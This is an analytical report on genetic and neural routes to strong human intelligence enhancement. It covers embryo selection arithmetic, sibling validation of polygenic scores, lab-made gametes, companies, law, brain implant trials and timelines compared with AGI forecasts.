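Parents can already choose embryos by predicted intelligence, but the expected gain is only a few IQ points. Genetic methods that might add 50 points mostly depend on laboratory-made eggs and sperm that develop normally, and nobody has yet produced a child from such cells. Either way, the children would need about twenty years to grow up. Strongly enhanced researchers would therefore be ready before the end of a long halt to AI development only if biologists learned to make these eggs and sperm early in the halt.

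### How embryo selection works

A woman having IVF takes hormones that make several eggs ripen at once. Doctors collect the eggs, and an embryologist fertilises them and lets the embryos grow for about five days. The embryologist removes a few cells from each embryo, and a laboratory reads the DNA at many places where people commonly differ. Software uses the results to calculate a polygenic score for each embryo. The clinic transfers the embryo the parents prefer to the womb, and tries another if the first doesn't lead to a birth.

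The expected gain is the standard deviation of predicted IQ among a couple's embryos, multiplied by how many standard deviations above average the best of *n* random draws from a bell curve is expected to be. This multiplier is 0.56 for two draws, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten.

The gains Bostrom gave in *Superintelligence* match a table in his 2014 paper with Shulman. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) explains that the table came from a simulation of 10 million couples and assumed a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points among embryos. The best of ten embryos would then have an expected IQ 11.5 points (1.54 × 7.5) higher than an embryo picked at random.

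A spread of 7.5 points would require a score that explained half of the variation in IQ, and no existing score comes close. If a score explains a fraction R² of the variation, the spread among siblings is 15 × √(R² × 0.5). The formula includes 0.5 because siblings differ less than strangers do. Each child inherits a random half of each parent's DNA, and this shuffling accounts for only about half of the genetic variation in the population. The other half is between families, so a couple cannot select for it. For a score that explains 12 per cent of the variation, the spread is 15 × √(0.12 × 0.5), or about 3.7 points.

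| Embryos | Best draw above average, in standard deviations | Gain with a spread of 7.5 points | Gain with a spread of 3.7 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.7 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 | 11.9 |

Shulman and Bostrom's table covered 2, 10, 100 and 1,000 embryos. The row for five is closer to what a typical patient has.

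Selecting from more embryos soon yields little extra gain. *How to Make Superbabies*, a LessWrong essay that favours strong enhancement, estimates a gain of 10.5 IQ points from selecting among 100 embryos and only one more point from 200. It concludes that parents will never get extraordinary children just by choosing from a larger batch.

Real patients gain less than the table suggests. The independent researcher Gwern, in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, put the typical number of embryos at about five, and some of those are lost in storage, fail to implant or miscarry. With the best score available in 2016, choosing among ten embryos would in theory have added about 3 points. When Gwern modelled the losses in two groups of real patients, the gain fell to between 0.4 and 0.7 points. Scores have improved since then, but embryos are still lost in these ways. If a couple has five embryos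 and each transfer has an even chance of producing a baby, the 4.3-point gain in the table falls to about 2.4, because the clinic often has to use the couple's second or third choice.

These gains are also averages. The score doesn't account for most of the differences in intelligence between siblings, so even when parents choose from ten embryos, a randomly chosen sibling would be more intelligent than the selected one about a third of the time.

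Gains this small would hardly change the supply of exceptional researchers. Roughly 100,000 babies a year are born through IVF in the United States. In an average group of that size, about 135 people would have IQs above 145, and adding 4.3 points to everyone would raise the number to about 330. But nearly 5,000 such people are already born nationwide each year. Shulman and Bostrom similarly concluded, in an abstract reproduced in MIRI's *New Paper* (2013), that selection alone might have significant effects over the next 50 years, but probably not drastic ones.

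### How well the scores predict differences between siblings

A given difference in genetic score often predicts a smaller difference in intelligence between siblings than between strangers, but the formula above assumes the two are equal. Parents who did well at school may pass on helpful variants and also provide a home full of books, so a score built by comparing strangers attributes the effect of the books to the variants. Most of this error disappears when researchers compare siblings, who grow up in the same home. It would also disappear among a couple's embryos, so sibling comparisons are the right test for embryo selection.

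Scores for education can lose most of their predictive power when siblings are compared. In an article from UC Davis, the researcher Emily Merchant says the most recent score explains about 15 per cent of the variation in schooling among unrelated white Americans, but only about 5 per cent among siblings. Lin (2026), in *What do polygenic scores really predict?*, reports that scores explain up to 18 per cent of differences in cognitive and educational outcomes, but notes that most studies compare unrelated people. Such figures are of little use for assessing embryos until somebody has tested the scores within families.

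The best current test of a polygenic score for intelligence is *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (April 2026). It uses a new score built from UK Biobank, a large British health database, with 4,642 pairs of siblings left out of the data used to build it. Among unrelated people, the score explained 16.4 per cent of the variation on a short reasoning test. A difference of one standard deviation in score went with a difference of 0.406 standard deviations on the test between unrelated people and 0.355 between siblings, so about 88 per cent of the effect remained between siblings.

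The square of 0.355 is 12.6 per cent, so the 12 per cent in the worked example is about right for this score. The paper argues that the score predicts ability better than this figure suggests. The reasoning test has 13 questions and takes a few minutes, and people who retake it often get a different result. This noise weakens the measured link between the score and a person's actual ability. A standard correction for the noise, together with the addition of 736 sibling pairs from an American study of children, raises the estimate from 0.355 to about 0.45. That implies a spread among embryos of about 4.8 points, and gains of 5.5 points from choosing the best of five embryos and 7.3 from the best of ten.

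The authors' company sells the score, and they did not publish exactly how they built it, so other scientists cannot verify the main prediction. One of the journal's three reviewers recommended rejecting the paper for that reason. The authors repeated the analysis with a score made from published data and say their conclusions held. But *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs for intelligence*, a study from King's College London, found a larger drop within families.

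The geneticist Sasha Gusev is more sceptical of the whole approach. In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, written before the April paper, he used a large sibling study to estimate that a score based on common variants could explain at most 14 per cent of the variation in IQ within families. Choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos would then add about 6 points. By comparison, he noted, one person's IQ result typically changes by 8 points when they retake the test a month later. He also noted that in several studies of behaviour, the variants that accompany a higher result when a child carries them seem to accompany a lower one when only the parents do. Nobody has a good explanation for this, which suggests that researchers don't fully understand what their scores measure.

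The April paper's uncorrected result is just under Gusev's ceiling, and its corrected result, about 20 per cent, is well over it. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how to treat noisy tests. The correction makes sense in principle, because parents care about a child's ability rather than luck on one short test, but it relies on knowing how noisy the test is. Who is right hardly matters to whether enhancement or machines will come first, because the difference between 6 and 7 points is very small compared with the 30 to 50 points that strong enhancement requires.

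Prediction is also less accurate for many families. Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* objects that nearly all of the research has used people of Western European ancestry. In the April paper, the score kept about 66 per cent of its effect among African Americans and 59 per cent among East Asian Americans, though the second figure comes from only 136 people.

### How selection might add 50 points

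Strong enhancement requires combining far more of the favourable variants than one couple's embryos would contain by chance. Researchers have proposed three main ways to do this.

Bostrom described iterated embryo selection, in which selection is repeated over several generations bred in the laboratory. He and Shulman thought each round might take six months or less. At 5.7 points a round, nine rounds would add about 50 points in four and a half years. It would probably take more rounds than that, because each one uses up some of the variation that the next depends on. Avoiding inbreeding would also require many donors, so the child would be less closely related to the parents who raised it. Shulman and Bostrom expected this to put some parents off.

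Chromosome selection could achieve more with just two parents. People carry their DNA in 23 pairs of chromosomes, and each parent passes on one from every pair, with some mixing between the two. In an ordinary embryo, high-scoring and low-scoring chromosomes largely cancel out. If laboratory workers could choose the better chromosome from every pair in both parents, the child's polygenic score would be 0.56 × √46, or 3.8 standard deviations, above the parents' average. This calculation treats all chromosomes as equally important and ignores the mixing. With a score that explains 12 per cent of the variation, the gain is worth about 20 IQ points. Only one embryo in 70 trillion would get the same combination by chance.

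On the same assumptions, taking the best two copies of each chromosome from five people instead of two would add about 45 points, though the child could have five genetic parents. This is hard to do because reading the DNA of a sperm or egg normally destroys the cell, and nobody has a reliable way to assemble chosen chromosomes into a complete human set.

Gene editing would insert the favourable variants directly. Gwern explains that a handful of edits would achieve almost nothing, because a typical variant adds perhaps 0.2 IQ points, so five edits would add one point at best. The variants in a polygenic score also often have no effect themselves and merely sit near the ones that affect intelligence. Selection still works with these variants because people usually inherit them together with the ones that matter, but editing them does nothing. If only one edit in ten hit the right variant,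 five edits would add a tenth of a point on average.

By the same figures, a gain of 50 points would take 250 correct edits, or about 2,500 edits in total if only one in ten were correct. In 2019 scientists made roughly 2,600 edits in a single cell, but they were editing sequences that repeat throughout the genome. Enhancement would need hundreds or thousands of different edits, each with some risk of damaging the DNA. Editing stem cells would be safer than editing an embryo, because scientists could make a few edits at a time, check the results and throw away damaged cells.

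In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen calculates that several of these methods could produce a genome whose polygenic score is 10 standard deviations above average. If the score explains 12 per cent of the variation in IQ, each standard deviation of score is worth √0.12, or a little over a third, of a standard deviation of IQ, so ten are worth at least 3.3 standard deviations, or about 50 points. He thinks one method might do this in a few months for very roughly $100,000. It would repeat the cell division that normally makes eggs and sperm, without growing embryos in between, but somebody would first have to get that division to work in cultured cells.

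The arithmetic is sound, but the calculation goes far beyond the data. If polygenic scores follow a bell curve, the highest among the world's eight billion people is only a little over 6 standard deviations above average. The calculation assumes the variants keep adding up the same way well past that point. Repeated rounds of breeding would also separate some variants from the neighbours that scores rely on, making the predictions less accurate. On the other hand, if the April paper's corrected figure is right, the same genome would be worth about 67 points.

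Even a gain of 50 points would fall short of what Benson-Tilsen hopes for, which is many people 7 standard deviations above the mean. He would expect one person in a trillion to reach that level. It corresponds to an IQ of 205, though a score that high may not be meaningful. Adding 50 points would produce such children only for parents whose children would otherwise average 155. Ordinary parents would have children with IQs of around 150, which still meets the definition of strong enhancement.

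Farm animals show how much selection can change a trait. According to Nautilus' *Super Intelligent Humans Are Coming*, breeding has changed some domesticated species by as much as 30 standard deviations, and broiler chickens are now more than four times as big as in 1957. These chickens suffer from weak legs and heart trouble. Turkheimer, in *The New Eugenics Companies*, warns that breeders who select for one trait always change others, sometimes fatally, and that nobody knows what would happen if people did the same to themselves.

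For modest selection, the evidence on side effects is fairly reassuring. The April paper compared its score with 20 psychological traits in American children and found that higher scores mostly went with good outcomes, such as fewer symptoms of attention disorders. It found no significant link with symptoms of autism. But those children all had scores within the normal range, so the results provide little evidence about a child with a score of 10 standard deviations. Turkheimer's warning applies much more strongly to such a child.

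### Eggs and sperm made in the laboratory

Repeated selection requires in vitro gametogenesis, and parents can't use a heavily edited stem cell until somebody can turn it into an egg, a sperm or a healthy embryo. The result also needs the right chemical marks on its DNA, which help determine which genes are active. Eggs and sperm each have their own pattern of marks, and for some genes these marks determine whether an embryo uses only the mother's copy or only the father's. If the pattern is wrong, the embryo may die or the child may be ill, even if every gene is correct.

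Benson-Tilsen considers this the main bottleneck. He thinks existing polygenic scores are good enough and that producing a cell with the desired genome is "probably not that hard". Scientists don't fully know which marks an egg, sperm or early embryo needs, or how to give them to a cell that started as another type. Some methods might avoid the problem by using chromosomes from natural eggs and sperm, which already carry the right marks.

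The technique for making eggs from stem cells is much more advanced in mice than in people. In 2016 the biologist Katsuhiko Hayashi and his colleagues produced healthy mouse pups from such eggs. In 2023 they made eggs from the cells of male mice, giving the pups two fathers, but only 7 of 630 embryos became live pups. A clinic could not offer human parents a procedure with that success rate, especially if some failures happened late in pregnancy.

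The human work is at an earlier stage. In September 2025 a team at Oregon Health & Science University put the nuclei of skin cells into donated human eggs and induced them to discard half their chromosomes, as a natural egg does. The team made 82 eggs this way and fertilised them. About 9 per cent grew for six days, the age at which a clinic might implant them, but all the embryos had abnormal chromosomes.

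This field is hard to forecast. *Iterated embryo selection*, an encyclopaedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a median Metaculus forecast of 2033 for the first birth from an egg or sperm made from stem cells. Gwern pointed out that stem cell research, unlike DNA sequencing, has no steady trend to extrapolate, and that success in the laboratory does not guarantee clinical use. People once expected human cloning to follow quickly from animal cloning, but as far as anyone knows it never has.

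Benson-Tilsen is more hopeful, arguing in the *FAQ* that scientists can quickly test most of the stem cell work in animals. The same techniques would also help infertile couples and prevent disease, so many people have reasons to pay for them. This is an advantage over most ways of enhancing adults. But the data from living people that he relies on cannot show whether manufactured eggs and sperm are safe. Some harms might not appear until the first children were teenagers, and a cautious regulator could insist on waiting that long.

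A first birth in 2033 would show only that one round of the process can produce a child. Strong enhancement through repeated selection needs perhaps nine rounds without a serious error building up, and getting from one round to nine by 2040 seems optimistic.

### What companies sell

By late 2026 several American companies were selling embryo selection, and at least two of them offered predictions of intelligence. Nucleus Genomics says it can screen embryos for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and predict traits such as height, eye colour and intelligence, according to the December CBS News report *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing*.

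Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reported in November that Nucleus's model projects a difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos. That appears to be the gap between the highest and the lowest. If so, the best embryo would be only about 7 points above the average one, close to the gain implied by the April paper's corrected figures. Even if the model is accurate, a couple who took 14.3 points as the benefit of the test would expect about twice what it offers.

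Its competitor Herasight doubts that, and on entering the market in 2025 accused Nucleus of making misleading and unreliable predictions, according to *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*. That article, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts the value of Herasight's own intelligence predictor at 6 to 9 points, which matches the arithmetic above for couples with many embryos. Herasight's *Building Better Scores For Embryo Screening* says the company tested its scores for 17 diseases within families, and argues that customers cannot interpret a company's results unless that company validates its scores properly and explains its methods.

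Parents may not select embryos for the largest possible gain in IQ. In the interview *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?*, the philosopher Jonathan Anomaly and the psychologist Russell Warne discuss why most parents do not simply choose the embryo with the highest predicted IQ. Parents also care about disease risks, and that embryo is seldom the one with the lowest risks.

EuroFertile's *Polygenic Embryo Screening (PGT-P)* (2026) reports that the American Society for Reproductive Medicine and the American College of Medical Genetics both consider polygenic screening unready for clinical use, though Herasight had already screened hundreds of embryos. According to Porneso's *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (2026), professional organisations have called the screening companies' promises premature and reckless, and scientists are divided. In three surveys cited in the Effective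 Altruism Forum entry, only 13 to 28 per cent of people approved of testing embryos for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom noted that attitudes to IVF were similarly cool before the first IVF baby was born in 1978 and improved sharply afterwards.

A few companies have also started work on editing embryos. Preventive, based in San Francisco, announced in October 2025 that it had raised about $30 million to research whether editing could safely prevent inherited disease. The Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was among its backers. Manhattan Genomics, another American start-up, has similar aims. Neither company proposed to edit for intelligence, which would be much harder than correcting one faulty gene because so many variants affect intelligence.

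### What the law allows

Only one scientist has publicly acknowledged starting pregnancies with edited embryos. In 2018 He Jiankui announced in China that he had edited twin girls as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child from an edited embryo was born later. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and since 2021 Chinese criminal law has explicitly covered implanting edited embryos.

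In 2020 the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and her colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Five of the 75 allowed some exceptions, and no country expressly permitted the practice in general. In countries that have ratified it, the Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention, a 1997 treaty on medicine and human rights, bans genetic changes intended to pass to descendants.

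British law lets scientists edit embryos for research under licence, but they must destroy them within 14 days and may not implant them. British clinics may test embryos only for serious medical conditions, which rules out selecting for intelligence. The United States restricts selection much less, but since the 2016 budget, Congress has used a clause in the federal budget to bar the Food and Drug Administration from acknowledging any application to implant an edited embryo. No clinical trial can legally begin without the agency, so in practice this is a ban. Congress has to renew it each year and could end it by leaving the clause out.

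In May 2025 three international organisations for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium on gene editing that children could inherit. If governments followed that advice and allowed the first pregnancies as soon as the moratorium ended, the children would turn 20 in about 2055.

These laws affect the three methods differently. A ban on editing doesn't automatically cover repeated selection, because selection only rearranges variants that people already carry. But many countries have separate rules about creating embryos for research or using artificial eggs and sperm, and repeated selection would create and discard a great many embryos. Parents might travel to a country with looser rules. In *Optimized Offspring*, D'Agostino (2026) observes that some families are already buying a possible genetic advantage that others can't.

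### The wait for children to grow up

A child conceived in 2027 will turn 20 around 2047. Two of the February 2026 forecasts described earlier gave an even chance of AGI by 2033, seven years after they were made. If the chance that AGI has not arrived keeps halving every seven years, it would fall to a quarter in 2040, and the child would have about a one-in-eight chance of turning 20 before AGI arrives.

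Parents conceiving in 2027 can only buy ordinary embryo selection, which would give their child perhaps 2 to 7 extra IQ points. Strong enhancement will take longer to arrive, and the later it starts, the lower the odds that the children grow up before AGI. The last column of the table uses the forecast of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, who expect AGI much later. Their forecast implies about a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050.

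| Child conceived in | Turns 20 around | No AGI yet, if that chance halves every seven years | No AGI yet, on the expert panel's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 (ordinary selection) | 2047 | 12.5% | 64% |
| 2033 (median date for a first birth from laboratory-made eggs or sperm) | 2053 | 7% | 56% |
| 2040 (optimistic date for strong enhancement) | 2060 | 3% | 49% |

The bottom row also assumes that strong enhancement works and is legal somewhere by 2040. If the chance of that is one in three, the row's figures drop by two-thirds, to about 1 per cent on the seven-year assumption and 16 per cent on the expert panel's forecast.

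If the chance that AGI has not yet arrived halves every seven years, AGI has a constant chance of about 9.4 per cent a year of arriving. Uncertainty about that rate makes a long wait more likely, as it did in Benson-Tilsen's calculation, so the chance of reaching 2047 without AGI is probably higher than one in eight for anyone who gives AGI even odds of arriving by 2033. Forecasters have given earlier dates since February, which lowers the chance again.

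The table also counts people as ready to contribute at age 20. Its end point is the arrival of AGI, not superintelligence, and it leaves out any halt to AI development.

AI could shorten the laboratory stage by helping biologists work out which chemical marks an egg needs. If it made strong enhancement possible in 2030, ten years earlier than the table assumes, children conceived then would still not turn 20 until around 2050. On the seven-year assumption, they would have about a 9 per cent chance of reaching that age before AGI. AI good enough to solve the problem that quickly would also be a reason to expect AGI sooner.

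## Neural interfaces and other ways to enhance living adults

A treatment that made adults much more intelligent would avoid the wait of about twenty years for enhanced children to grow up, and its first patients could be scientists who already know their fields. Nobody has such a treatment. Brain implants are restoring much of paralysed people's ability to speak, type and use a computer, but they don't make anyone better at solving problems. Drugs taken to improve thinking have small effects, and doctors have so far used gene therapy and cell transplants in the brain only to treat disease.

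### How an implant records, decodes and stimulates

Neurons signal to each other with brief electrical pulses called spikes, and an electrode close enough to a neuron can pick them up. Vance describes Neuralink's first operation on a patient, in January 2024, in which a surgeon removed a disc of skull and a robot sewed very fine threads fitted with electrodes into the part of the brain that controls movement. Most university teams instead press in small, stiff arrays of electrodes that look like beds of needles.

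*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) explains step by step how one of the best systems works. The patient is a man with ALS (amyotrophic lateral sclerosis), a disease that destroys the nerve cells that control movement. It had left him paralysed and made his speech very hard to understand. In 2023, when he was 45, surgeons at the University of California, Davis implanted 256 electrodes in the area of his brain that controls the muscles of speech.

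The system measures the voltage at each electrode 30,000 times a second. Software counts the sharp drops that indicate a spike nearby and measures how strong the signal is overall. That gives two numbers per electrode, or 512 in all, 50 times a second. A neural network trained on sentences the man has tried to say turns these numbers into probabilities for the 39 sounds of American English. A language model then searches a vocabulary of 125,000 words for the most likely ones. When he finishes a sentence, a larger language model chooses among the best candidates, and a synthetic version of his old voice can read the result aloud. The signals drift from day to day, so the software keeps retraining itself while he uses it.

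The implant therefore reads instructions on their way to the muscles, after the man has decided what to say. This is enough to restore speech, but it does not let the computer help him think.

Electrodes can also stimulate the brain, using a small current to make nearby neurons fire. Chandrasekaran, Wandelt and colleagues (2026), in *A neuroprosthesis for restoring hand movement and sensation*, report on an implant that restored both in one person with complete tetraplegia. Neuralink is developing a vision implant called Blindsight. Musk has said it will let even people blind from birth see, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says Neuralink is ready to cure blindness*.

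Stimulation is cruder than recording because each pulse activates many neurons at once. It works best for the senses, where scientists know roughly which patch of brain corresponds to which fingertip or part of the visual field. There is no similar map for ideas, so nobody knows what pattern of pulses would teach someone a theorem.

The closest thing to an implant that improves thinking is a memory device that Hampson and colleagues tested in 2018 on epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains. The team recorded each patient's brain activity during successful remembering and played those patterns back during later tests, in which patients had to recognise pictures they had seen shortly before. Scores rose by about a third. But many people with this kind of epilepsy have poor memories, so the result may be another case of restoring a lost ability.

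### What the trials have achieved

The Davis patient used his implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over 19 months without researchers present. He produced 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute and kept a full-time job. Before that, he could manage 6.3 words a minute with a head-controlled mouse.

In October 2026 Neuralink announced early results from VOICE, its own speech trial. IT Home (2026), a Chinese technology site, reports that one participant reached 75 words a minute in the first week of use, with errors in 5.8 per cent of words and a vocabulary that was again 125,000 words. Neuralink plans to include about six people, and the trial's main purpose is to count harmful events during the year after surgery.

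Huxiu (2026), a Chinese business site, points out that Neuralink has not said whether 75 words a minute was a peak or an average, or whether the participant was reading set sentences or speaking freely. The Davis results show how much the difference between set sentences and free speech could matter. When the Davis patient copied sentences, the latest decoder got 99.2 per cent of words right. At that rate, about 92 per cent of his everyday sentences, which averaged nearly 11 words, should have been entirely correct, but only 53 per cent were. If his errors were spread evenly, that implies an error in about 6 per cent of words, almost the same as Neuralink's figure. The gap is partly due to the older decoder he used for most of the trial, and partly to his being tired or talking at length.

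Accuracy and vocabulary have improved much more than speed. The first device to decode words from a person who could not speak had a vocabulary of 50 words in 2021, and two better ones in 2023 got about a quarter of words wrong, according to Scientific American's *Brain-to-Speech Tech Good Enough for Everyday Use Debuts* (2024). Those two decoded 62 and 78 words a minute, compared with about 140 in normal conversation. Three years later, the best systems make about a quarter as many errors at roughly the same speed.

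Paradromics' *Clinical Study* warns that speeds in words per minute can also hide delays. The Davis system shows words as the man speaks, but it took a median of 5.2 seconds to finalize a sentence of 20 words or more.

Typing with a neural interface is closer to normal. *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (2026) describes a system in which two paralysed people typed by trying to move their fingers on an imaginary keyboard. The faster one reached 22 words a minute, about three times his starting speed. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) puts his errors at 1.6 per cent of words. According to *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex*, he improved with practice while the decoder's design stayed the same, so some of the progress comes from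 patients learning a skill. Neuralink's participants have reached 40 words a minute by a similar method, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). Smartphone users average 36, with errors in 2 to 5 per cent of words, according to Live in the Future's *110 Characters Per Minute, 1.6% Errors*.

Researchers measure cursor control in bits per second. Choosing one square out of 1,024 conveys 10 bits, so a person who chooses correctly once a second scores 10. Healthy people using a mouse score 8 to 10. The Davis patient scored 2.9, though his electrodes were in the speech area. Neuralink's record is 11.32, according to iXBT (2026), a Russian technology site.

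Part of Neuralink's improvement comes from a decoder that it trained on more than 50,000 hours of signals from its participants. The decoder turns noisy, drifting spikes into a steadier description of brain activity. It keeps working for weeks instead of days, and some participants now spend ten minutes a week on calibration instead of ten minutes a day. Neuralink has also demonstrated a cursor that jumps straight to the target the user has in mind.

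| Task | System | Tested in | Speed | Errors | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | Davis (Card and colleagues) | One man, 19 months at home | 56 words a minute, average | 47% of sentences not perfect at first | About 140 words a minute |
| Speech | Neuralink | One person, first week | 75 words a minute | 5.8% of words | About 140 words a minute |
| Typing | BrainGate, a university trial | Two people | 22 words a minute, best | 1.6% of words | 36 words a minute on a phone |
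| Typing | Neuralink | Some of 21 participants | 40 words a minute | Not reported | 36 words a minute on a phone |
| Cursor | Neuralink | Record for one user | 11.32 bits a second | Included in the score | 8–10 bits a second |

Neuralink's main American rival, Paradromics, put its first long-term implant into a patient in June 2026. Paradromics (2026) announced that by September the patient, a woman in her sixties with a disease similar to ALS, was answering open questions and talking to her grandchildren on the phone through the device. The company gave examples of perfect sentences but no overall speed or error rate. It also found distinct patterns for speech she only imagined, which might eventually let people communicate without the effort of trying to move their mouths.

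In March 2026 China approved the sale of a brain–computer interface to help people with spinal injuries grip objects, according to Huxiu. Speech implants are still experimental everywhere.

All of these devices restore abilities that healthy people have. Only the cursor record seems to exceed normal performance, which counts against a remark in a feature carried by techyes that it is a "false assumption" that implants will ever outpace the healthy body. But the margin is small, and a healthy person doing the same task has to push a mouse across a desk. A programmer who could point a quarter faster would save a few minutes a day but would be no better at solving difficult bugs.

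### Whether a faster connection would help

People who want implants for healthy users often start by pointing out that the brain takes in far more information than it can express. Social Capital, an investment firm, puts the input at about a billion bits a second and the output at 10. It compares the brain to a computer with fibre-optic internet that can only reply through a 1990s modem, and concludes that people need an upgrade.

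Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister reached the opposite conclusion from much the same figures in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025). A very good typist produces 120 words a minute, or about 10 letters a second. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, which makes the typist's rate about 10 bits a second. Zheng and Meister found rates of the same order in people playing video games, memorising cards and solving Rubik's cubes. Because the results were so similar across different tasks, they argued that the limit is the speed of thought, and that the hands and mouth already keep up with it. A faster connection from the brain would then carry no extra information, and they suggested that a telephone would serve Musk just as well.

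The trial results fit this argument fairly well. By the same conversion, 75 words a minute is about 6 bits a second and ordinary conversation about 12. The equipment can carry far more. Perkins, Trumpis and colleagues (2026), in *Information transfer rate exceeds 200 bits/second*, measured over 200 bits a second through Paradromics' implant in sheep, compared with estimates of about 10 for electrodes on the brain's surface and 1 for devices inside a blood vessel. But they did this by playing coded sounds to the sheep and checking how well the implant's signals identified them. The result therefore shows how much the implant can carry, but not how fast a brain could produce information worth sending.

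If Zheng and Meister are right, the megabit connection that Musk hopes for would be about 100,000 times faster than the person using it. Sending more information into the brain wouldn't help much either, as Bostrom argued, because the eyes already supply more than people can think about.

The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski replied that 10 bits a second is too low because it leaves out the fast, mostly unconscious work of controlling the body, such as staying upright on a moving bus. They are probably right about the brain as a whole, but research depends on the slow, deliberate kind of thinking that Zheng and Meister measured.

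An implant could speed up some kinds of work without speeding up thought. An engineer who can picture a mechanism in a moment may need an hour to draw it, and an implant that could read the picture directly would save her most of that hour. Current decoders can't do this because they read the commands for movement. It is also unclear how complete such mental pictures are before people try to draw them.

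### Connecting parts of the brain to each other

The limit on behaviour applies to the output of a whole person. Inside the brain, millions of fibres work at once, and an implant that joined one area to another would bypass that limit. Benson-Tilsen considers this the most interesting use of electrodes. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, he argues that connecting a brain to a computer offers no obvious route to much better thinking, because nobody knows how to write a program that transforms signals in a way that is useful to neurons. Other neurons can already organise themselves when connected.

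His evidence that connections matter is that long insulated fibres take up about half of the human brain but only about a tenth of a rodent's. These fibres use a great deal of energy and space, so evolution presumably kept them because the benefit of fast communication between distant areas outweighed this. Metal wires are faster and thinner. He proposes putting electrodes that can both record and stimulate into several areas and wiring them together.

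He estimates that this would need more than a million connections to have a major effect on problem-solving, whereas current implants provide fewer than 10,000. The million is a guess, and evidence from epilepsy surgery suggests it may be too low. Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the bundle of about 200 million fibres that joins the two halves of the brain, and the patients' IQ scores usually change little. Adding one million connections might therefore do little good. The comparison is imperfect, because the two halves developed while connected for decades, and an IQ test may miss what these patients lose in creative work.

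Electrodes also carry signals in only one direction at a time. Neurons that connect naturally regulate each other, and Benson-Tilsen warns that learning may depend on this feedback.

Linking two people's brains might need about a hundredth as many connections, which he thinks could be feasible soon and worth trying. He doubts it would greatly improve their philosophical problem-solving. Two colleagues can already talk, so a link would help only if what they can't put into words is useful and the other person could understand it. He also mentions connecting a brain to extra tissue grown in a dish, but someone would first have to grow tissue that can do useful thinking.

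### How long a million electrodes would take

Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes, and reaching a million would take about 9.9 doublings. In 2011 Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found that the number of neurons scientists could record at once had doubled about every 7.4 years since the 1950s. If electrode counts grew at that pace, reaching a million would take about 73 years.

That trend is for laboratory recordings, mostly in animals. The number of electrodes in human implants has grown somewhat faster. The first patient in the BrainGate trial received 96 electrodes in 2004, and Neuralink's first patient received 1,024 twenty years later, which is a doubling every 5.9 years. Two data points are weak evidence of a trend, but they suggest that the arrival of a well-funded company has not yet changed the pace much.

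Neuralink plans to raise the number of electrodes in its implant to more than 3,000 in 2026, 10,000 in 2027 and 25,000 in 2028, according to McGill's *2026 Annual Report*. Measured from the first operation in 2024, that would be a doubling every ten or eleven months. These are the company's hopes, and the report still gives 1,024 electrodes for the device in clinical use, so a doubling every year is a reasonable optimistic case.

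The last two columns of the table use the same two forecasts of AGI as the estimates for genetically enhanced children.

| Electrodes double every | A million by | No AGI yet, if that chance halves every seven years | No AGI yet, on the expert panel's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.4 years | 2100 | Under 0.1% | 21% |
| 5.9 years | 2085 | 0.3% | 29% |
| 1 year | 2036 | 37% | 81% |

In the optimistic row, the hardware would exist about a decade before a child conceived in 2027 turned 20. But Benson-Tilsen thinks a million electrodes would only make a large effect possible. Researchers would still have to find out where to put them and what signals to send.

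More electrodes may not be the most useful improvement for now. The Davis implant has a quarter as many electrodes as Neuralink's and runs at three-quarters of its speed, and much of the recent progress has come from better decoders. Decoders benefit directly from AI, but they can only decode the signals that the electrodes pick up.

### Damage to the brain and the risk of surgery

Inserting an electrode into the brain tears small blood vessels. The immune system treats the electrode as a foreign body, and over the following months supporting cells may form a scar around it that pushes neurons away and weakens the signal. The brain also shifts slightly inside the skull whenever the head moves, while a stiff electrode stays in place. Neuralink uses flexible threads to reduce this problem, but threads can slip out. In its first patient only 10 to 15 per cent of the electrodes were working after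 the threads retracted, and in the second about 39 per cent were, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. At 39 per cent, a million working connections would need about 2.6 million electrodes, or 1.4 further doublings.

Other implants have lasted better. On each of the four arrays in the Davis patient's brain, more than 90 per cent of the electrodes could still detect spikes after 19 months. Paradromics reported in October that signals had stayed stable in two sheep for over four years. *Current status and future prospects of brain–computer interfaces* reports that one person with late-stage ALS used a different kind of implant at home for about seven years.

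Benson-Tilsen thinks tissue damage could rule out very large implants. He notes that current electrodes kill more neurons than they record. If each electrode killed ten neurons, a million electrodes would kill ten million. That is less than a thousandth of the roughly 16 billion neurons in the human cortex, but the losses would be concentrated in the areas the implant was supposed to improve. The implant would be worthwhile only if the new connections added more than the damage took away, and nobody has shown that they would.

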